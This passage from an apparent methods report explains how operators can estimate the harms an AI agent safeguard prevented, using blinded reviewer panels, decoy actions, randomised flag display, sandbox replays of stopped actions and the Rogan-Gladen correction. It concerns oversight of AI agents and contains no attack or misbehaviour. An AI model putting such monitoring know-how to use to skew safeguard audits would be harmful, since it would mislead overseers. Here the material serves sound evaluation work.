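Guidance for cervical screening recommends decoys for the same reason. *Audit of cervical cancers in a screening programme*, from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), warns that hindsight bias will lead reviewers to find abnormalities in 30–50% of earlier slides from women who later developed cancer. For programmes that want to check for this effect, it recommends including at least one control slide per case and at least 100 per age group, and having the slides read both blind and unblinded. It also recommends adding slides that had raised a false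 alarm, so that the control slides are not all easy.

Few cervical screening programmes use control samples or blind review when they audit interval cancers. *Interval cancer audit and disclosure in cervical screening programmes* (2021) surveyed 17 countries and regions and found that 11 audited these cancers. Only four of those used control samples, and only three reviewed the slides blind.

### Fingerprint lineups

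Fingerprint examiners normally compare a print from a crime scene with a single print, which they know is the suspect's. Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013), in *Forensic science testing*, proposed the filler-control method, which adds "fillers", prints from people known to be innocent. The examiner has to say which print matches, if any, without knowing which is the suspect's. A match with a filler is an error, so laboratories can estimate error rates from real cases.

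The fillers are also meant to stop information about the suspect, such as a confession, from influencing the comparison. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017) tested this in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* and concluded that it worked. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* repeated and extended their work with novices, and again found that lineups neutralised the effect of such information. A second experiment suggested that using lineups only to verify an earlier decision would also help. An operator with little time could save decoys for a second panel that checks the first one's verdicts.

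More recent experiments show that the method has drawbacks. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had 347 undergraduates and then 105 forensic science students compare fingerprints. Each participant judged eight cases, and the suspect's print matched the crime-scene print in four of them. One group saw only the suspect's print, while the other saw it among three fillers that looked similar to the crime-scene print.

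| Verdict | Undergraduates, no fillers | Undergraduates, fillers | Forensic students, no fillers | Forensic students, fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Matched a filler when the suspect was innocent | n/a | 60.1% | n/a | 53.1% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects mainly by diverting wrong matches away from them, not by making participants more careful. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates without fillers declared a false match in 35.7% of cases. Those with fillers did so in 73.3%, but most of these matches were to a filler. When guilty and innocent suspects were equally common, a match to the suspect was correct about 74% of the time with fillers and 65% without. However, participants with fillers missed many more guilty suspects, and their "no match"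 verdicts were less informative.

Fingerprint examiners in the experiments could choose at most one print, so a filler could draw a match away from the suspect. A panel shouldn't expect its decoys to reduce false alarms in this way, because reviewers of agents' actions give each file its own verdict and can call both a decoy and a stopped action harmful.

The experiments also show why an error rate measured on decoys may not apply to the real cases. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates matched each of the three fillers 20% of the time on average, but the suspect 13% of the time. The fillers were apparently easier to mistake for a match than the innocent suspects' prints. Similarly, decoy deletions that look more alarming than the stopped ones would make the panel's false-alarm rate look too high, and trivial decoys would make it look too low.

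Rath and colleagues had expected fillers to reduce overconfidence, because participants learned immediately when they had picked one. Instead, the undergraduates' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points with fillers and by less than one point without them, perhaps because fillers made the task harder. Telling reviewers that they have just condemned a decoy is therefore unlikely to improve their judgment, and it could mislead them, because they may have been right to condemn it.

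None of these studies tested whether decoys reduce the bias caused by a safeguard's flag. The Stockholm study used them to counter the knowledge that every patient had developed cancer, and the fingerprint studies used them to counter information about a suspect. Like a flag, both kinds of information lead experts to expect a particular answer, so it is reasonable to think that decoys would also reduce flag-induced bias, though by how much is unknown.

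### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Decoys work only if experts can't spot them, and the Houston Forensic Science Center has unusually good data on this. Its quality division makes up evidence with known answers and submits it as ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the division submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Of the 901 that the laboratory completed, analysts recognised only 51 as tests, or about 6%. They may have suspected others without reporting it.

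Before starting, the laboratory studied how evidence reached each section so that the tests would arrive in the same way. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, blind testing depends on having case managers between the analysts and the people who request tests. The tests are rare, and the forensic statistics centre CSAFE describes a target of 5% of each section's output in the previous year. The programme is still running, and its 2025 goal for toxicology alone was 156 tests, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

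Houston's samples have known answers, so they are closer to control actions than to decoys, but the lesson about disguise applies to both. Real decoys are easier to disguise because they come from the same agents and logs as the stopped actions and don't have to be invented. But reviewers who know that the pile contains decoys will look for them harder than Houston's analysts look for one test among twenty cases, so a safeguard's operator shouldn't count on a detection rate as low as 6%.

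### When harmful actions are rare

Most decoys will be harmless, so adding them lowers the share of harmful actions. If 40% of 120 stopped actions and 5% of 120 decoys are harmful, the share falls from 40% to 22.5%. Experiments suggest that such a change can affect verdicts in either direction.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss a target more often when targets are rare. Later studies have repeatedly found the same effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport security game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that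 appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite effect. The researchers showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Participants who saw the same proportion throughout didn't change their answers. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the effect, nor did paying them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and participants called fewer dots blue.

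The last of the seven studies is the most relevant to a panel. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments, which ranged from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. Similarly, a reviewer who has read thirty harmless files in a row might start to see deleting an old backup as dangerous.

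Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 participants who learned after each display whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Among the 98 who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but it increased false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found a similar pattern. People became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare, but only if they received feedback. Without it, there was at most a weak tendency in the other direction.

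Panels reviewing stopped actions get no feedback, because nobody knows the right answer. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, points out that screeners would not be needed if somebody already knew whether their decisions were right. The main risk of adding many harmless decoys is therefore probably extra false alarms rather than extra misses. False alarms would inflate the count of prevented harms, which is the error that decoys are supposed to expose. But reviewers would also call more of the decoys harmful, which would give the operator some warning.

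The operator should keep the proportion of decoys constant throughout the review, since Levari and colleagues found a shift only when the proportion changed. Reviewers should also start with a practice batch that has the same proportion of decoys and isn't scored, because they may bring habits from their normal work. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just finished a block with feedback in which disease was rare remained more reluctant to report disease in the next block. An engineer who spends all day handling mostly false alerts may bring the same reluctance to the panel.

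Letting reviewers correct a verdict before they submit it also helps. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on a case file is less likely to make such slips than someone who looks at a picture for a few seconds, so all the results from visual search are only a rough guide to panels.

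### Inserting known threats

Airports keep screeners alert in a different way. Their X-ray systems can insert an image of a fake threat, such as a gun, into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices it. A safeguard review could do the equivalent by adding some actions that are certainly harmful.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in the laboratory. Participants searched for a rare T among Ls. They missed fewer of the rare targets when the researchers inserted extra displays known to contain a T, followed by feedback. In another experiment with two rare targets, T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the inserted displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that the inserted displays drew participants' attention to the features of the letter they contained. The displays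 didn't make participants search more items or report a target more readily.

For a panel, this means an inserted command to erase the main production database would probably do little to help reviewers notice a subtle danger, such as a yearly billing job. The inserted actions would have to resemble the dangers reviewers tend to miss. The operator also has to exclude them from the count and from the decoy results.

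### How many decoys to use

Published studies have no standard ratio of controls to cases. IARC found between 2 and 30 controls per case in the literature, the four cervical programmes in the international survey used one or two, and the Stockholm study used seven. Screening programmes have a reason to use many controls, since they want to imitate daily work, where disease is rare. A safeguard review mainly needs enough unflagged actions to keep reviewers unsure which actions were stopped and to allow a fair comparison.

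Suppose a panel of three judges 40% of 120 stopped actions and 15% of the decoys harmful. The table shows how the number of decoys affects the margin of error for the 25-point difference, and how many hours of reading the decoys add if each file takes a reviewer 15 minutes.

| Decoys | Share of files that the safeguard stopped | 95% margin of error for the difference | Extra reading for three reviewers |
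|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | ±13 points | 45 hours |
| 120 | 50% | ±11 points | 90 hours |
| 360 | 25% | ±10 points | 270 hours |
| 840 | 12.5% | ±9 points | 630 hours |

Using more than 120 decoys adds a lot of work and little precision, because the 120 stopped actions limit how precise the comparison can be. Extra decoys do make any given file less likely to be a stopped action. But with 840 decoys, if 5% of them were harmful, only about 9% of the whole pile would be, and the effects of rarity would become a greater concern. One decoy per stopped action is a sensible starting point.

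Reviewers should know that the set includes both stopped and unflagged actions, because otherwise they may assume that the safeguard stopped everything in it. They shouldn't know the proportion, because if they knew that the safeguard had stopped half of the actions, some might try to call about half of them harmful.

### A review with 240 files

An operator with 1,000 stops in its log could run such a review as follows.

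1. Draw 120 stopped actions at random.
2. For each one, list the unflagged actions from the same month with the same tool, permissions and type of task, and pick one at random. Write down the matching rule before anyone looks at the candidates.
3. Blind all 240 files by the same procedure.
4. Divide the files into six blocks of 40, with 20 stopped actions and 20 decoys in each. Put each decoy in a different block from its matching stopped action, so that reviewers don't compare the two directly.
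5. Shuffle the files within each block separately for every reviewer, and vary the order of the blocks too.
6. Reveal nothing until the reviewer has finished all six blocks.

The blocks keep the proportion of decoys steady, and the shuffling prevents tiredness from affecting one kind of file more than the other. Tiredness matters because each reviewer now has 60 hours of reading instead of 30. For three reviewers, the total rises from 90 hours to 180. At 20 minutes a file, preparation takes 80 hours instead of 40, so the decoys add 130 hours of reading and preparation.

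Suppose the panel calls 48 of the 120 stopped actions (40%) and 18 of the 120 decoys (15%) harmful. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 36, so these reviewers do see more danger in the stopped actions. Subtracting 15% from 40% and reporting 250 prevented harms in the log would be wrong, because some of the 18 decoys may really have been harmful, and the false-alarm rate applies only to the stopped actions that were harmless, not to all 120.

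If the panel had called 45 decoys harmful instead of 18, the difference would be only 2.5 points. The operator would then have no good evidence that the safeguard picks out the dangerous actions among similar ones better than chance. It should examine the decoys before publishing any count.

An operator that can't spare the extra hours should review fewer stopped actions rather than leave out the decoys. Reading 60 stopped actions and 60 decoys takes no longer than reading 120 stopped actions. The smaller sample increases the margin of error for the difference from 11 points to about 15, but a panel that reads only stopped actions can't measure the difference.

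## Measuring the bias in a panel and correcting the count

Decoys can reveal that reviewers see more danger in stopped actions than in similar ones, but not how much a visible flag changes a verdict. An operator can measure the flag's effect by showing it for a randomly chosen set of stopped actions and hiding it for the rest. If reviewers also judge some actions whose effects are known, the operator can estimate how often they are wrong and use that rate to correct the count.

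### Showing the flag at random

Suppose an operator with 1,000 stopped actions in its log draws 240 at random and splits them randomly into two groups of 120. The case manager blinds all 240 files in the same way, except that the files in one group have an extra line giving the safeguard's flag and the reason for it. Six reviewers each judge 20 actions from each group, so every action gets one verdict. A verdict counts as "harmful" if the reviewer puts the chance of harm at 50% or more.

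| Flag | Judged harmful | Share | Prevented harms in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 72 of 120 | 60% | 600 |
| Hidden | 50 of 120 | 42% | 417 |

The two groups contain different actions, unlike the matched twins in the studies of physicians, but only chance decided which group each action went into. Any difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the way the operator ran the two groups. Agarwaal and colleagues could not be as sure about their ads, because they did not assign the reviews at random.

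Reviewers should judge the hidden group first. Someone who has already read 20 flags knows what the safeguard tends to flag and may look for it in files shown without flags. With this order, though, the effects of tiredness or practice could be mistaken for an effect of the flag. The operator can check for this by comparing each reviewer's first ten verdicts with the next ten, all made before the reviewer sees any flags.

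The hidden files should also state that the flag is withheld. Otherwise reviewers may take its absence to mean that the safeguard detected no danger, which would exaggerate the difference. Both halves should include decoys, marked "not flagged" in the second, but the calculations should exclude the verdicts on them.

### How large the difference could really be

The variance of a share is the share times one minus the share, divided by the number of files. For two separate groups the variances add up, and the square root of the total is the standard error of the difference:

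√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 120 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

95% interval = 18.3 ± 1.96 × 6.3 ≈ 6 to 31 points

The flag very probably raises this panel's verdicts, but the operator can't tell whether it adds 60 harms to the count or 310.

The same quantities determine how many files the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 42%, each group needs about:

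(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.58) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 117 files

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller differences take far more files to detect. A difference of 9 points, between 51% and 42%, would take about 480 files per group, nearly the whole log. An operator that tests 40 files and finds no significant difference therefore has little reason to stop blinding its reviewers.

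### Why 240 verdicts are not 240 independent answers

These formulas treat every verdict as independent, but one reviewer's verdicts all reflect the same temperament and experience. Suppose the operator had shown flags to three of the reviewers and hidden them from the other three, with 40 files each. One unusually strict reviewer would then affect 40 verdicts in the same group. If differences between reviewers account for just 5% of the variation in verdicts, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

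1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

The 120 verdicts in each group would be worth about 41 independent ones. The margin of error would rise from 12 to 21 points, and the interval would include zero.

The invented operator avoided most of this problem by having everyone judge both kinds of file, so a strict reviewer raises both shares. A simple analysis is to treat each reviewer's difference between the two shares as one observation. If the six differences are 35, 30, 20, 15, 10 and 0 points, their average is 18.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 32. This interval is only slightly wider than the earlier one, but it also allows for some reviewers being more easily swayed than others.

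Having all six reviewers read every file would add verdicts but not files, and verdicts on the same file tend to agree. A regression model can account for similarities between verdicts that share a file or a reviewer. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) used such a model, with separate effects for people and news articles. In that study, people changed 20% of their decisions after a detailed AI explanation and 8% after a brief one, though the AI's label also differed between the two versions of some articles. An operator could test whether its safeguard's long reasons have a similar influence by adding a third group of files that show the flag without reasons.

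Actions from the same agent run may also resemble one another. The simplest solution is to sample one action per run. Another is to resample whole runs when estimating uncertainty, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole scientific papers instead of individual comparisons.

### False flags on decoys

Some of the 18-point rise may reflect real dangers that reviewers noticed because of the flag. A stricter test is to attach false flags to decoys chosen at random, so that a flag is no evidence about the action. If reviewers call 15% of unflagged decoys and 30% of falsely flagged ones harmful, the extra 15 points are flag-induced bias. The operator can also tell reviewers that the safeguard approved an action it really stopped, to see whether this makes them miss harm.

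Michael Bernstein, who also worked on the study of mock jurors, ran both tests on radiologists with Atalay and other colleagues in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They first read the X-rays without AI. In the other three readings, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that one of the researchers had chosen.

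When eight X-rays of people without cancer were falsely labelled "abnormal", radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 51% without the label. When four cancers were falsely labelled "normal", the share they missed rose from 3% to between 21% and 33%. These figures come from only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had partly seen through the cover story.

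The false "abnormal" labels had slightly more influence when radiologists thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86%) than when they thought it would be deleted (80.5%). A panel that sees flags may likewise agree with them more often if management can look up who disagreed.

False flags have the drawback of deceiving people. Bernstein and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and explained the deception afterwards. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, family doctors received some inaccurate AI diagnoses and learned this by e-mail once they had finished. In a company, the damage may last longer, because engineers who discover that their employer planted false flags may stop trusting the real ones. Warning reviewers that some flags are false avoids the deception but probably weakens their effect.

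Running the test on AI reviewers deceives nobody. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) attached wrong labels to 219 messages that people had already classified, and the AI judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

Control actions are usually a better choice for human panels. If the operator finds out that a stopped action would have been harmless, it can show reviewers the real, mistaken flag without lying to them.

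### Replaying stopped actions

Engineers can find out what a stopped action would have done by restoring the system's earlier state in an isolated copy and running the action there. They can do this only if the operator saved that state when the safeguard stopped the action. The copy also needs to include everything the harm would depend on. For example, deleting the customer table would look harmless in a copy that lacked the yearly billing job. It would also look harmless in a complete copy if engineers only watched it for an hour, instead of moving its clock forward to December and running the job.

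In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters to restore a sandbox's state accurately. They saved the state before risky steps and reran agents from it to predict how often the agents would do harm if a safeguard refused an action and let them try again. For two versions of the safeguard, they predicted harm in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs, and live tests found 28.8% and 16.5%. In another test, one agent took over a workspace from another, and the live harm rate was 11.5%. Starting the second agent from the saved workspace gave about 12%, but starting it in a clean workspace gave 17.8%, because the first agent's changes were missing. Predicting what an agent does after a refusal is a different task from replaying the refused action, but both require an accurate copy of the state.

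The operator can test its copy on actions that ran. *ReplayRCA* (2026) re-executes every recorded action, checks that each result matches the original exactly, and includes replays of the agent's own action as a placebo. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes publishing a "replay certificate" that reports how often restored runs agree with the originals. If replays of 50 deletions that ran reproduce the known effects in only 35 cases, replays of stopped deletions are too unreliable to serve as the truth.

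Someone also has to decide whether a change to the copy counts as harm. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) replayed AI models' stored tool calls in a simulated organisation. Of the 14,499 responses that an AI judge rated as carrying out a harmful request, only 74% changed anything. Some calls had no effect because they filtered job candidates by attributes missing from the simulated records, though they might have worked on a real database. The simulation could also record a deletion when the file did not exist. Bonás and colleagues therefore caution that neither a change nor the lack of one proves whether a response was harmful.

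An operator that replays only the easy cases, such as file deletions, and asks engineers to guess the rest, such as the effects of e-mails, should report the two results separately. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow need an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who could were supposed to get a phone call about a week later. Treating the two checks as equivalent made the test look better at ruling out fractures than it was.

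If the operator can replay a random sample of all its stopped actions, it can estimate how many were harmful without a panel. If 42% of 200 replays cause harm, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, roughly half that of the corrected panel estimate below. A panel is useful when many actions can't be replayed, such as messages whose effect depends on how a customer reacts.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

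In the invented example, the operator replays stopped actions until it has 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. It mixes these 200 controls into the review. For each control, one reviewer judges the file with the flag hidden and another judges it with the flag shown. At 15 minutes each, the 400 extra readings take 100 hours.

The hit rate is the share of harmful controls that reviewers call harmful, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless controls that they call harmful. Together with the true share of harmful actions, these determine the share that a panel will report:

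observed share = hit rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain its use in epidemiology, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It works in the same way for human reviewers:

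| | Flag hidden | Flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 41.7% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 85% | 92% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 36% |
| Corrected share | (0.417 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 42.2% | (0.60 − 0.36) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 42.9% |
| Corrected count | 422 | 429 |

The two corrected counts should be close, because both groups are random samples from the same log. If they are far apart, the operator has reason to suspect its controls.

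The controls also show how much of the 18-point difference was error. The flag raised the hit rate by 7 points and the false alarm rate by 26. About 42.5% of actions were harmful, so the extra hits account for 0.425 × 7 ≈ 3 points of the difference and the extra false alarms for 0.575 × 26 ≈ 15. In this example, the flag helped reviewers recognize a few more harmful actions but mostly led them to call harmless actions harmful.

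With the flag hidden, the correction barely changes the count because the errors nearly cancel. Reviewers would miss about 63 of the 422 harmful actions and wrongly condemn about 58 of the 578 harmless ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which searched AI agent add-ons for security flaws, also needed only a small correction. Its classifier found flaws in 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction raised this to 26.5%. The errors would not cancel if nearly all the stopped actions were harmless.

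The operator must use the error rates that belong to the verdicts it is correcting. Applying the hidden-flag rates to the shown-flag verdicts gives:

(0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) ≈ 67%, or 667 prevented harms

This correction leaves the count further from the truth than the uncorrected 600. An operator can easily make this mistake by testing reviewers in a blinded exercise and then applying the results to ordinary reviews where everyone sees the flag.

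### The uncertainty of the corrected count

The correction makes the interval wider, because dividing by the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate magnifies every error. The controls also add uncertainty of their own. The variance that Edwards and colleagues give, with n files, a harmful controls and b harmless ones, is:

[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + hit × (1 − hit) × true² ÷ a + false × (1 − false) × (1 − true)² ÷ b] ÷ (hit − false)²

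With the flag hidden, this gives a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from about 290 to 554 prevented harms. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly and that several alternatives ignore the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each group, which gives about 290 to 557 with the flag hidden and 229 to 609 with it shown. Even after a proper correction, showing the flag reduces precision about as much as discarding half of the files and controls.

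These intervals treat the log as a sample from an unlimited population of similar actions. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) derives a variance for a finite list, but using it with 120 files out of 1,000 would make the interval only slightly narrower.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of controls between harmless and harmful actions. The operator in the invented example would need roughly equal numbers of each. If its panel had called only 15% of the stopped actions harmful, most of the uncertainty would come from false alarms, so about 165 of the 200 controls should be harmless.

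Edwards and colleagues describe a case with too few such controls. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were consistent with an infection rate near zero or one of 9%. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

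### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes that the panel judged a random sample of the stopped actions, that the operator classified the controls correctly, and that reviewers make errors at the same rates on the controls as on the real files. Lee and colleagues point out that the proportion of harmful actions can differ between the controls and the real files, because the formula uses separate error rates for harmful and harmless actions.

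Equal error rates are the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the operator uses only easy controls, such as commands to erase the production database and commands to delete an empty folder. Even with the flag shown, reviewers might recognise 99% of the harmful ones and condemn only 5% of the harmless ones. The corrected share would then be:

(0.60 − 0.05) ÷ (0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 59%

The operator would report 585 prevented harms and say that it had corrected for reviewers' errors, although nearly all of the flag's effect would still be in the figure. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn of the same problem in medicine, where comparing severe cases with healthy people can make a test look more accurate than it is. Actions that can be replayed may also be easier to judge than those that can't. If the operator has enough controls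 of each kind, it should correct the counts for deletions, payments and permission changes separately and add up the results.

Old or borrowed error rates are risky for the same reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used an AI judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate. It appeared 12.7 points behind in the judge's raw verdicts, and 33 points behind after both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates. An operator comparing two safeguards should therefore measure its reviewers' errors separately for each.

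The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the count. If a majority of three reviewers decides each case, and each reviewer has a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the majority will have rates of about 94% and 3%, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. Correcting the majority's count with the individual rates would give the wrong result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in checks of AI agents that handle transactions, where the available hit rate of about 20% applied to kinds of failure, but the count was of conversation turns.

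The formula divides by zero if reviewers call harmless actions harmful as often as they do harmful ones, in which case their verdicts contain no information about harm. It can also give an impossible result. If a panel with a 10% false alarm rate judges only 8% of the stopped actions harmful, the corrected share is −3%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the controls don't match the real files, and reporting the share as zero would hide that.

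Without any controls, an operator can still calculate a range for the number of prevented harms. If the hit rate is between 75% and 95% and the false alarm rate is between 5% and 20%, an observed share of 42% implies between about 290 and 520 prevented harms, before sampling error. Statistical models can also estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. But Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues report in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data well yet give different error rates. These models are a poor substitute for controls when a flag may have led all the reviewers to make the same mistake.

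### Questions to ask about a published count

The STARD guidelines contain a 30-item checklist for studies of medical tests. A shorter list, partly based on it, is enough to judge a claim like "our safeguard prevented 600 harms last year".

1. What did reviewers estimate? The count needs the likelihood of harm, not whether the stop was justified, and should make clear whether repeated attempts at the same action count once or several times.
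2. How did the operator choose the actions? They should be a random sample of all stops, and the operator should report how many files reviewers couldn't judge and how it counted them.
3. What could reviewers see? Look for a statement that they recorded their verdicts before learning the flag, its reason, any risk score or any outcome.
4. Did the files include decoys, and how many of those did reviewers call harmful?
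5. Did the operator measure the effect of the flag on this panel? It should report the difference with its interval and the number of reviewers.
6. How did the operator establish the true effects of its control actions, and were they as hard to judge as the real ones?
7. Can a reader redo the correction? This takes the uncorrected share, the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the number of files behind each, all from reviews run under the same conditions.
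8. Does the interval include the uncertainty from the controls and allow for several verdicts coming from the same reviewer?
9. Who chose the reviewers and paid for the review, and did the operator write down its method before it saw the verdicts?
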